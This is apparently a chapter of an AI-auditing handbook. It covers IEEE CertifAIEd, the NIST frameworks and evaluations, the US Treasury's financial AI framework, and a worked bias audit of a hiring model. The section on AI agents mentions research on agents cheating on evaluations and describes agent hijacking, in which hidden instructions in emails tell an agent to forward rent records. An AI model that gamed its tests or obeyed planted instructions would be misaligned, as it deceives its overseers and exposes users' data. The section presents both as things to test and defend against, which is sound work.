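The IEEE Standards Association's *AI Ethics Certification* describes a certification process with four phases. An authorised assessor first agrees the scope with the client. The two then draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, which determines the criteria that apply. In the third phase, the client gathers evidence for each criterion, with feedback from the assessor, and compiles it in a Case for Ethics document. Finally, an authorised certifier independently reviews that document, writes a report, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public registry.

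The assessor is therefore partly a coach, and the independence of the result depends mainly on the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about advice to clients. A buyer should ask who the assessor and certifier are, because AI developers can also become assessors. LG AI Research did so in 2024, according to IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*.

The scheme was first tested in practice at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna. The group had built a system that sorts more than 1,000 customer emails a day into about 15 categories. A person then reads and answers each email. Dietmar Schabus, the group's data scientist, described the pilot in the IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*.

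Five IEEE experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk to be low and selected only some of the accountability criteria. The company then had to provide evidence on 43 criteria, from error analysis to human authority over the system. Its 150-page Case for Ethics included screenshots, meeting minutes and organisation charts. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), a slide presentation given at an Austrian government event, shows that IEEE led the risk rating, the choice of criteria and the final evaluation, while the company described its system and supplied the evidence.

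The panel gave feedback on every criterion, including how far the company met it and what the company could improve, which is more useful than a pass alone. But Schabus worked for the certified company, so his praise for the scheme's rigour is not independent evidence.

*City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (IEEE Standards Association, 2021) announced the result. The pilot covered one email sorter at one city-owned group, though the title could suggest that IEEE had examined all of the city's AI. The assessors did not apply the separate criteria for bias or privacy. Leaving them out may have been reasonable for a low-risk system, but anyone who relies on a mark should ask which criteria the assessors used.

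The testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance. The process took about a year and ended in summer 2024. TÜV SÜD said the criteria came from IEEE 7000-2021. However, the accountability, transparency and bias criteria that the JRC reviewed date from December 2019, before IEEE finished that standard. A CertifAIEd mark therefore does not prove that a company followed the steps in IEEE 7000.

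It is unclear how many systems hold the mark. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* links to the registry but does not give a total, and the announcements from Vienna and TÜV SÜD cover only two. The association's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 300 assessors in July 2026, with their countries and levels of authorisation.

Buyers also need to distinguish the mark from a newer logo that reads "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed assessor can award this logo after a basic review, but the IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing &amp; Product Registry Program* states that this review does not meet the certification requirements. The assessed company pays 499 dollars a year for a registry listing and can upgrade to full certification for 2,999 dollars. Since products with either logo can appear in a CertifAIEd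 registry, a listing alone does not prove certification.

### How IEEE and ISO documents fit together

The JRC study is the most detailed comparison of IEEE's documents with the requirements of the AI Act. Two experts separately reviewed each of eight documents, then agreed on scores from 0 to 1. Each score is roughly the share of a legal requirement that the document covers, multiplied by the depth of that coverage. For example, a document that covers three-quarters of a requirement at three-quarters of the ideal depth would score 0.56. A dash means that the experts gave no score because the document contained little of use on that point.

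| AI Act requirement | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 (draft) | IEEE 7003 (draft) | Accountability criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Transparency to users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Record keeping | – | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

IEEE 7001 did best on record keeping. It did less well on transparency to users because the law lists specific items for a product's instructions, and the draft covered few of them. The last column covers one of the sets of criteria behind CertifAIEd. The experts found about half of that set too abstract, repetitive or remote from the law. They also criticised wording in the transparency set, such as "appropriate" and "be mindful of", which leaves much to the individual assessor. The study did not review the guidance IEEE later added on applying the criteria.

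The study found that IEEE and ISO/IEC documents often complement each other. ISO/IEC 23894 helps an organisation manage its own risks but contains little that an auditor could test, whereas IEEE 7000 leads to requirements for a particular product. On bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes measures and methods, and IEEE 7003 adds a checklist of the ways bias arises. IEEE 7001 sets goals for explanations without specifying how to reach them, while ISO/IEC TS 6254 catalogues techniques. The experts warned that some of those techniques may not show how a system really reached its decision.

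An auditor of the care-home assistant could combine the three standards in the same way. IEEE 7000 would show where the requirement on intimate reminders came from, ISO/IEC 42001 would show whether the company keeps checking it, and IEEE 7001 would show whether anyone could reconstruct a failure.

The scores are out of date. The JRC compared the documents with the Commission's April 2021 proposal, and the EU has since adopted a final text. IEEE has published 7001 and 7003, and ISO/IEC 42001, then a committee draft, is now in use. The study recommended that European committees draw on IEEE's work, but JTC 21's own texts, such as the draft prEN 18286 on quality management, have replaced that work as the main guide to what a provider will have to show. Anyone auditing against the AI Act should start from the law and those texts, and use the IEEE standards where they require more detail about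 a product than the European ones do.

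## Using NIST's framework and measurements as criteria

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes how an organisation should handle AI risk, but nobody can pass or fail the framework as written. NIST also tests how well software works, which produces numbers that an auditor can compare with a limit.

### What the framework contains

The AI RMF is for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST calls it "use-case agnostic", meaning it does not address any particular use, such as lending or medicine. The table applies the framework's four core functions to a fictional bank that uses AI to decide mortgage applications.

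| Function | What the organisation does | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities, and builds a culture of managing risk | Name the person who can switch the tool off |
| Map | Works out the system's purpose, whom it affects and what could go wrong | Identify the risk that the tool rejects women who would have repaid |
| Measure | Tests for those risks and tracks them | Compare the tool's errors for women and men |
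| Manage | Decides which risks to treat first, and treats them | Retrain the tool, or send borderline cases to a loan officer |

Govern covers the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system at one stage of its life. The four functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which states an outcome in a sentence or two.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

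- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about it, and someone answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can find out how it works and what its results mean
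- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: the organisation keeps harmful bias under control

Fairness and privacy can conflict. To check whether its tool is fair to an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which some would rather keep private. The organisation has to decide how to balance the two.

A profile adapts the framework to a sector, technology or use. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in April 2026. The generative AI profile describes 12 risks, including confident false statements, and suggests actions to address them.

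An organisation can also write its own profiles, one describing its current practice and one describing its target. An auditor could use the target profile as criteria, but the organisation would then be setting the criteria for its own audit. NIST is revising the framework on White House orders, so everything here refers to the 2023 edition.

### Why nobody can fail it

Under MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on fairness, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.11*. The bank would achieve this outcome if it tested its mortgage tool, found that the tool wrongly rejected twice as many women as men, and filed the report. Subcategories under Manage deal with responding to risks, but the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

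Other outcomes are vague about how much an organisation must do. For example, under one subcategory in the Playbook, NIST's companion to the framework with suggestions for each outcome, organisations integrate the characteristics of trustworthy AI into their policies and procedures. One auditor might accept a single paragraph in a policy, while another might want evidence from every team.

The framework also doesn't specify which of the 72 outcomes an organisation needs to achieve. A supplier that says it "complies with the NIST AI RMF" therefore gives a buyer very little information. The buyer should ask which subcategories the supplier used, what evidence it has for each and who judged that evidence.

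NIST left out limits for a good reason, since a hospital and a music app should not tolerate the same error rate, but somebody has to set them before an audit can start. Matching the framework to a list of controls does not set those limits by itself. The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, links its entries to the AI RMF in its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). Its entry on bias, *AI TEVV Fairness & Bias Assessment*, only calls for mechanisms to examine fairness and bias, so the bank with the unfair mortgage tool would meet it too.

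### Turning one subcategory into a test

A collection of controls for AI in finance, published on GitHub, is more specific. Its *Control 2.11* cites MEASURE 2.11 and, for some systems, calls for a review of the methods, results and fixes by someone independent of the model's owner. The accompanying page, *Verification & Testing*, lists evidence to collect and two numerical limits, both "within ±5%". These limits are the project's own and have no authority from NIST, but they are a useful example.

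An auditor could build a control for the mortgage tool in the same way:

| Part of the control | Wording for the mortgage tool |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The bank evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (MEASURE 2.11) |
| Requirement | Before each release, staff who did not build the tool shall compare its decisions for women and men |
| Evidence | A description of the test data, the tool's raw outputs, the calculations and a record of any fixes |
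| Pass condition | The gap between women and men is at most 5 percentage points on each of three measures |
| Consequence of failure | The bank shall not release the tool until it passes a new test |

The three measures are the approval rate for all applicants, the rate for those who repaid and the rate for those who defaulted. Comparing the first rate across groups tests demographic parity. The other two together test equalized odds, which means the tool treats equally creditworthy people alike whatever their group.

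Suppose the auditor runs the tool on the records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose loans have ended:

| Measure | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 727 of 1,000 (72.7%) | 756 of 1,000 (75.6%) | 2.9 points | Pass |
| Those who repaid | 697 of 850 (82%) | 712 of 800 (89%) | 7 points | Fail |
| Those who defaulted | 30 of 150 (20%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 2 points | Pass |

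The tool turned down 18% of the women who repaid and 11% of the men who repaid. An auditor who looked only at overall approval rates would have passed it. But a larger share of the women repaid, so a fair tool would probably have approved a larger share of women than of men.

The result also depends on how the limit is worded. "Within ±5%" could mean five percentage points or 5% of the other group's rate. The last row passes on the first reading because 20% and 22% differ by two points, but it fails on the second because 20% is about 9% lower than 22%.

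The test also leaves out everyone the bank rejected in the past, because the bank has repayment records only for its borrowers. If it used to reject good applicants from one district, the test will not reveal that. Rewording the test cannot fix this limitation, so the auditor should report it next to the result.

### The Treasury's version for banks and insurers

The most extensive attempt to make the AI RMF auditable is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as adapting NIST's framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial firms.

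The announcement does not say how many control objectives the framework has, but press reports such as American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* put the number at 230. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) confirms this, listing 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with using it.

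A control objective makes one of NIST's subcategories more specific. In KPMG's example, a subcategory under Govern states that the organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements on AI. Under the corresponding objective, GV-1.1.1, the organisation builds those requirements into its policies and operations and checks compliance as the law changes. An auditor could ask for the list of laws, the date of its last update and one procedure the organisation changed as a result.

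A reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence in all. The controls are illustrations, so a bank can use others. Even with these samples, many objectives lack a limit. For example, Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises objective 2.10.1 under Measure as examining an AI system's privacy risks, documenting the results and having ways to manage incidents. An auditor can fail a bank for having no record of such an examination, but not for finding a serious risk and accepting it.

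Each firm fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, and the number of objectives that apply rises from 21 at the first stage to 230 at the last. A bank that understates its use of AI could therefore avoid up to 209 objectives, so the auditor should check the stage first. The bank with the mortgage tool belongs at the last stage if the tool makes its own decisions in a critical part of the business and uses sensitive data. If the bank has instead placed itself at the second stage, which is for non-critical tasks, the auditor should reject that answer and use all 230 objectives.

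More than 100 financial institutions took part in the work, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the result. The criteria are therefore independent of any one bank but not of the industry. The institute also lobbies on related questions. In its *Response to Consultation*, it told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a decision. It wanted supervisors to rely mainly on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation instead. That may be realistic, but rejected applicants have an interest in knowing why they were turned down.

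FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) likened the framework to a new sheriff, although firms do not have to use it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that also sells advice on the subject, expects the framework to matter anyway. Its *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicted that bank examiners would ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works.

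A bank's examiners may not work from the same list, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its own framework for examiners. OCC (2026) covers testing, documentation and independent challenge, among other topics.

### What NIST measured in face recognition

NIST has been measuring software for much longer. Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score, and whoever runs it chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

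In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a study of how these errors differ between groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government collections of police mugshots, visa photographs, and photographs from immigration applications and border crossings.

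False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups. With most algorithms, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women generally had more false positives than men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may matter, though the study did not test causes. False negative rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

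Suppose a bank's app lets customers log in with their faces. If the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, a stranger from the customer's own group is 100 times more likely to get into an account in the second group. The average rate for all customers would not show this difference.

The 2019 figures are out of date because they describe the software available then. NIST has continued the evaluation, which it renamed the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation in 2023. Developers submit new algorithms, and NIST publishes results for each one, including false positive rates by age, sex and region of birth. Algorithms differ too much for one range to describe them all. An auditor should therefore quote the current entry for the exact version the client uses, with its date, instead of the "10 to 100 times" from 2019. If the developer never submitted that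 version, the auditor has no NIST result to quote.

### Why a common test on unseen data is stronger than a document review

An auditor reviewing documents might find that a face recognition company tested its software on 5,000 pairs of staff photographs and found no false positives. Even an honest, well-written report of this test would prove little, because with no errors in 5,000 independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 comparisons without an error for each group.

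NIST's test is large enough, and it also removes most of the developer's influence over the result. NIST runs the software itself, scores all developers the same way and uses photographs they have not seen, so a developer cannot choose the easiest photographs or tune its software to the ones in the test.

Keeping test questions secret matters even more for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that may include published test questions. Suppose a model would correctly answer 60% of a 500-question test if it had seen none of the questions, but 100 of them were in its training data, with answers. If it gets all 100 right and 60% of the other 400, it scores 68%, which overstates its ability by eight points.

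*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST opened a platform that grades models on data it keeps from their developers. The platform starts with models that analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). Developers can submit models, and organisations can submit their own data to find out how leading models perform on them. An auditor could now suggest submitting data to a client that uses an image-analysis model in one of those fields, but the platform cannot yet help with a mortgage tool or a housing chatbot.

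An auditor should treat a NIST test score as evidence about the software, and use documents and interviews to learn how people run it. Even if the score is good, NIST's photographs may be sharper than those from a camera in a dark doorway, and the score doesn't show whether a guard can overrule a false match.

### Newer documents on testing AI

NIST has also published general advice on evaluation, much of it still in draft. In March 2026, slides by NIST (2026) listed AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 as publications but AI 800-2 as a draft.

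| Document | Subject | Status | What an auditor could use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Its three groups of practices, as a checklist for reading a test report |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | Published | Its methods for calculating how uncertain a score is |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | Published | Background for asking what a company tracks after release |
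| AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon, a method for building one's own tests | Initial public draft, August 2026 | Its structure, as a way to plan a test |
| SP 2400-801 | How far AI raises users' abilities | Initial public draft, November 2026 | Ideas for a trial, cited as a draft |

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, divides the draft's advice into three steps: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. An auditor can follow the same steps to examine a supplier's claim that its housing chatbot is "92% accurate". A general-knowledge benchmark would fail at the first step because it contains nothing about rent support. NIST adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

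AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions they represent. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. Suppose a chatbot for tenants answers 170 of 200 test questions correctly, so its accuracy on the test is 85%. If those questions are a random sample of what tenants ask, its accuracy on tenants' questions in general is probably between 80% and 90%. With a pass mark of 83%, the chatbot passes on the test questions, but the auditor cannot be confident that it would pass in use.

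The uncertainty grows if the questions resemble one another. If the 200 questions were 40 topics with five versions of each, and answers within a topic tended to be right or wrong together, the range could widen to about 76% to 94%. AI 800-3 recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can account for such patterns. They describe the uncertainty more precisely than a simple average, but only if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

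TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into a customised assessment. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. For the housing chatbot, an Event might be a session in which Somali speakers ask about rent support, and a Tool might be the form on which two people mark the answers. Their marks would supply data on a Block about accuracy.

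This flexibility helps an auditor who has to design a test for an unusual system. It is less helpful if the supplier designs the test, because the supplier could leave out the session in Somali. An auditor who receives a finished TEVV-Athlon should therefore compare its Events with how people use the system. NIST's planned zero draft on testing would leave this flexibility in place, since NIST intends it as a general framework without detailed methods.

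NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened SP 2400-801 for comments until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the difference AI makes to what people can do, and the usual way to measure it is to give a task to some people with AI and others without. Such trials need many participants. If 20 of 50 people succeed with AI and 12 of 50 without it, the uplift is 16 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 34. An auditor should not accept this result as proof that the AI helps or that it doesn't.

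### What exists for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as sending email or buying goods, so an error can do damage before anyone notices it. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, launched a programme with three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity. The initiative is a plan of work, so an auditor cannot use it as a criterion.

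The early steps of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) were mostly consultations. NIST invited comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, which concern how a system knows which agent is acting and what that agent may do. The request on security drew about 400 responses. In March NIST listed guidelines on agent security as upcoming. Its draft catalogue of attacks, published in November, focuses on agents and could at least help an auditor and a supplier use the same names for the same attacks.

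The most practical resource is a test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, built an imitation of Google Workspace and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved test code publicly. If a housing office lets an agent handle tenants' email, a tester could edit various messages to include a hidden instruction to forward rent records, then count how often the agent obeys. The office would set the highest acceptable rate, which might well be zero for a failure this serious.

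Even zero successes in 100 attempts would not prove that the agent is safe. NIST warns in its slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods. CAISI therefore built a system that searches for stronger attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. It also published research on agents that try to cheat on evaluations, so an auditor should read the record of the agent's actions as well as its score.

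*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, mainly for organisations that work with highly capable agents. (NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity.) One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. An auditor could turn this into a requirement that a named person who did not run the agent sign off the containment check before the restart. A restart at 14:00 with a signature from 16:00 would then clearly fail.

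## A worked audit of a hiring tool for bias

None of the ISO/IEC, IEEE or NIST documents on bias sets a pass/fail threshold for hiring tools. The client or the auditor has to choose the threshold, so the same results can lead to a pass or a fail depending on that choice.

In this invented case, a logistics firm uses a model to score applications for warehouse supervisor jobs and shortlists everyone who scores above a cut-off. The firm asks an auditor whether the model treats men (group A) and women (group B) fairly.

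### What the standards contain on bias

The auditor first checks what each document could contribute.

| Document | What it contains on bias | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A duty to assess the risks of an AI system, including its consequences for people | Whether the firm considered that the model might wrongly reject women |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Definitions of fairness measures and explanations of how bias arises | Nothing by itself, because it has no requirements |
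| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Requirements for setting limits, testing and comparing groups | Whether the firm set a limit before the test and gave its reasons |
| IEEE 7003 | A "bias profile", and criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias | Whether the firm kept the profile and used the model only for jobs it was designed for |
| NIST AI RMF | An outcome under which the firm evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Whether a documented evaluation exists |

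ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), or TR 24027, leaves the main decisions to its users, who choose the characteristics to examine, the measure to use and the "delta", the largest difference between groups they will allow. IEEE 7003, which IEEE (2024) describes as a set of processes and methods, doesn't set a limit on this difference either.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is the most useful of the five for this audit. Under the final draft of June 2024, an organisation must decide before evaluating the system how much error it will tolerate. It must justify its criteria in writing and make them testable, and any criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical. It must also test on data it did not use for training, compare groups and record why it chose its measures. The auditor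 should check the wording in the edition published in October 2024 before citing a clause.

The auditor could fail the firm for choosing its limit after seeing the results. But a very loose limit would pass if the firm had justified it in advance, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft partly guards against this by requiring the firm to declare who took part in the decision, and requiring those people to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The auditor can ask whether any of them represented applicants.

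The firm's model can discriminate even though it never sees an applicant's sex, because a title such as "Mr" or a previous occupation can stand in for it. ISO/IEC TR 24027 illustrates this with a similar shortlisting tool. For the comparison between groups, the draft of TS 12791 allows the firm to keep applicants' sex apart from the training data and use it only for testing.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

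Over six months the model scored 1,000 applications. It shortlisted 180 of 600 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so for women it is 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70. New York City's bias audit law uses the same kind of ratio.

The best-known limit comes from US hiring guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The model's ratio of 0.70 is below that limit. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) discussed how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools.

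The rule is only a rough guide. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A low ratio also does not prove that an employer broke the law. If someone sues and shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

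The auditor also has to allow for chance, because another 1,000 applicants would give a slightly different ratio. The usual calculation uses logarithms, since the uncertainty in a ratio is lopsided:

- The natural logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357.
- Its standard error is √(1/84 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600) = 0.115.
- The 95% interval on the logarithmic scale is −0.357 ± 1.96 × 0.115, or −0.583 to −0.131.
- Converting back from logarithms gives 0.56 to 0.88.

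The sample is therefore too small to show whether the model's long-run ratio is below 0.80. With the same selection rates, the firm would need about 2,900 applicants for the whole interval to fall below that limit.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the interval excludes 1, the ratio that would mean equal rates. A separate test also showed that if the model had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap of nine percentage points or more would occur in fewer than one in 500 samples of this size.

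With fewer applicants, the four-fifths rule can easily raise a false alarm. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and a model gives each applicant a one-in-five chance of being selected. The lower selection rate would still be less than 80% of the higher one more than half the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact between groups that did not differ. Adding a test of statistical significance removed many of these false alarms.

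The rule may not remain federal guidance much longer. On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that found the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment.) The opinion argues that making employers liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. It still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

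Despite the opinion, private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact and the guidelines remain in the federal code, as an employment lawyer explained in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. However, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An auditor who cites the rule should check its status and give the date. If the guidelines are rescinded, the firm could still keep 0.80 as its own limit, but the report should then attribute the number to the firm.

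### Counting only qualified applicants

The impact ratio treats all applicants alike, whether or not they could do the job. The firm's recruiters had also read every application, without seeing the model's scores, and marked 240 of the men and 120 of the women as qualified. This gives the auditor more to compare:

| | Men (group A) | Women (group B) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants shortlisted | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |
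| Applicants who were qualified | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 156 of 240 (65%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 6 of 280 (2.1%) |

The third row gives the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model selects. ISO/IEC define equal opportunity in TR 24027 as equal true positive rates across groups. In symbols:

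P(shortlisted | qualified, man) = P(shortlisted | qualified, woman)

Both sides equal 65%, so the model passes this test. It fails the four-fifths rule because that rule uses the impact ratio, which expresses demographic parity as a fraction, here 21% divided by 30%.

The two measures give different answers mainly because a larger share of the men were qualified. A group's selection rate has two parts, one from its qualified members and one from the rest:

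- Men: 40% × 65% + 60% × 6.7% = 26% + 4% = 30%
- Women: 30% × 65% + 70% × 2.1% = 19.5% + 1.5% = 21%

Qualified applicants account for 6.5 points of the nine-point gap. Even a model that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Its impact ratio would be 0.75, so it would also fail the four-fifths rule.

The other 2.5 points come from unqualified applicants, whom the equal opportunity measure leaves out. An unqualified man was about three times as likely as an unqualified woman to reach the shortlist. If the model had shortlisted unqualified women at the same rate as unqualified men, it would have chosen about 19 of them instead of six, and the impact ratio would have been 0.81, above the four-fifths line instead of below it.

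TR 24027 calls equality of false positive rates predictive equality, the half of equalized odds that equal opportunity leaves out. With a limit of five percentage points on each half, the model would pass both, because 6.7% and 2.1% differ by 4.5 points. It would probably fail a limit on the ratio between the two rates.

Either measure can mislead if the firm aims for it directly. The firm could reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by adding 12 unqualified women to the shortlist at random, which would not help any qualified woman. It could also reach that ratio by removing 23 men. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts use tests of selection rates to decide whether an existing practice needs more scrutiny, while developers use them as a target when building a model. After a firm has tuned its model to a test, the auditor needs other evidence that the model is fair.

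TR 24027 also mentions reducing the gap by using a different cut-off score for each group. The auditor should not treat this as a safe repair. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even neutral-looking steps as intentional discrimination if an employer takes them to change the racial balance, and it applies similar reasoning to sex. The firm would need legal advice before doing this.

### How the firm decided who was qualified

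The equal opportunity result depends on the recruiters' labels. Suppose the firm's written definition of "qualified" is three years of continuous experience as a supervisor. The auditor rereads the applications and finds 40 women and no men who had three years' experience in total but had taken a break, for example to look after a child. The recruiters had marked all 40 as unqualified.

If the auditor counts these women as qualified, 160 of the 400 women are qualified, the same share as among the men. The model shortlisted at most 84 of these 160, even if all six "unqualified" women on the shortlist are among those reclassified. The women's true positive rate falls from 65% to 52.5% or less, while the men's stays at 65%. With the same decisions, the model now fails equal opportunity by at least 12.5 points.

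The impact ratio is still 0.70, because it does not use the labels. But the firm can no longer attribute the gap to a shortage of qualified women.

Whether a career break matters depends on the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law asks of any screening device whether it measures what the job requires (Burrows, 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). The 1978 guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence for this. For the warehouse job, the firm could show that:

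- people with continuous experience later perform better as supervisors (criterion-related validity)
- the selection test is representative of important parts of the work (content validity)
- the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as the ability to plan a shift (construct validity)

The Office of Legal Counsel would ask much less of the firm. It counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for each kind of study and considers this an unlawful burden. In its view, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and the employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The firm might meet that standard by saying that recent experience is useful, whereas under Burrows' approach it would probably need evidence.

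ISO and IEC do not settle this dispute, but their draft of TS 12791 gives the auditor some relevant questions. The draft requires an organisation, where appropriate, to evaluate how a label that stands in for something unobservable can have unintended effects. "Qualified" is such a label, because nobody can see from an application how well a person would run a warehouse. ISO and IEC also warn against assuming that labels made by people are of high quality.

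The auditor should therefore have two people independently mark a sample of applications, with names and dates removed, and compare their answers with the recruiters'. The auditor should also find out whether the model was trained on the same recruiters' earlier decisions. If it was, a high true positive rate may mean only that the model reproduces their judgments well. Job performance would be a better test, but the firm can observe it only for the people it hired.

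### What the auditor and client still have to choose

The standards leave several choices open, including the labels. Each alternative in the table is defensible, and the extra figures are invented.

| Choice | What the firm proposed | An alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men and women | Women under 50 and women over 50, each compared with men | 72 of 300 younger women (24%) and 12 of 100 older women (12%) made the shortlist, so the ratios are 0.80 and 0.40 |
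| Measure | Equal opportunity | Impact ratio | The model fails instead of passing |
| Threshold | A gap of at most 5 percentage points | No gap larger than 5 points anywhere in the 95% interval | The model fails, because the true gap could be about 10 points either way |
| Sample | Everyone the model scored | Everyone who applied, including 100 men and 200 women whom an earlier question about licences ruled out | The impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.54 |
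| Data source | The firm's records | Pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's name | The test would show whether names matter but could miss the effect of career breaks |

The first row illustrates TR 24027's warning that a system can seem unbiased on two characteristics separately and still be biased against people who combine them. Younger women narrowly meet the four-fifths rule. The auditor should also compare older women with older men, because the older women's low rate could be due to age alone.

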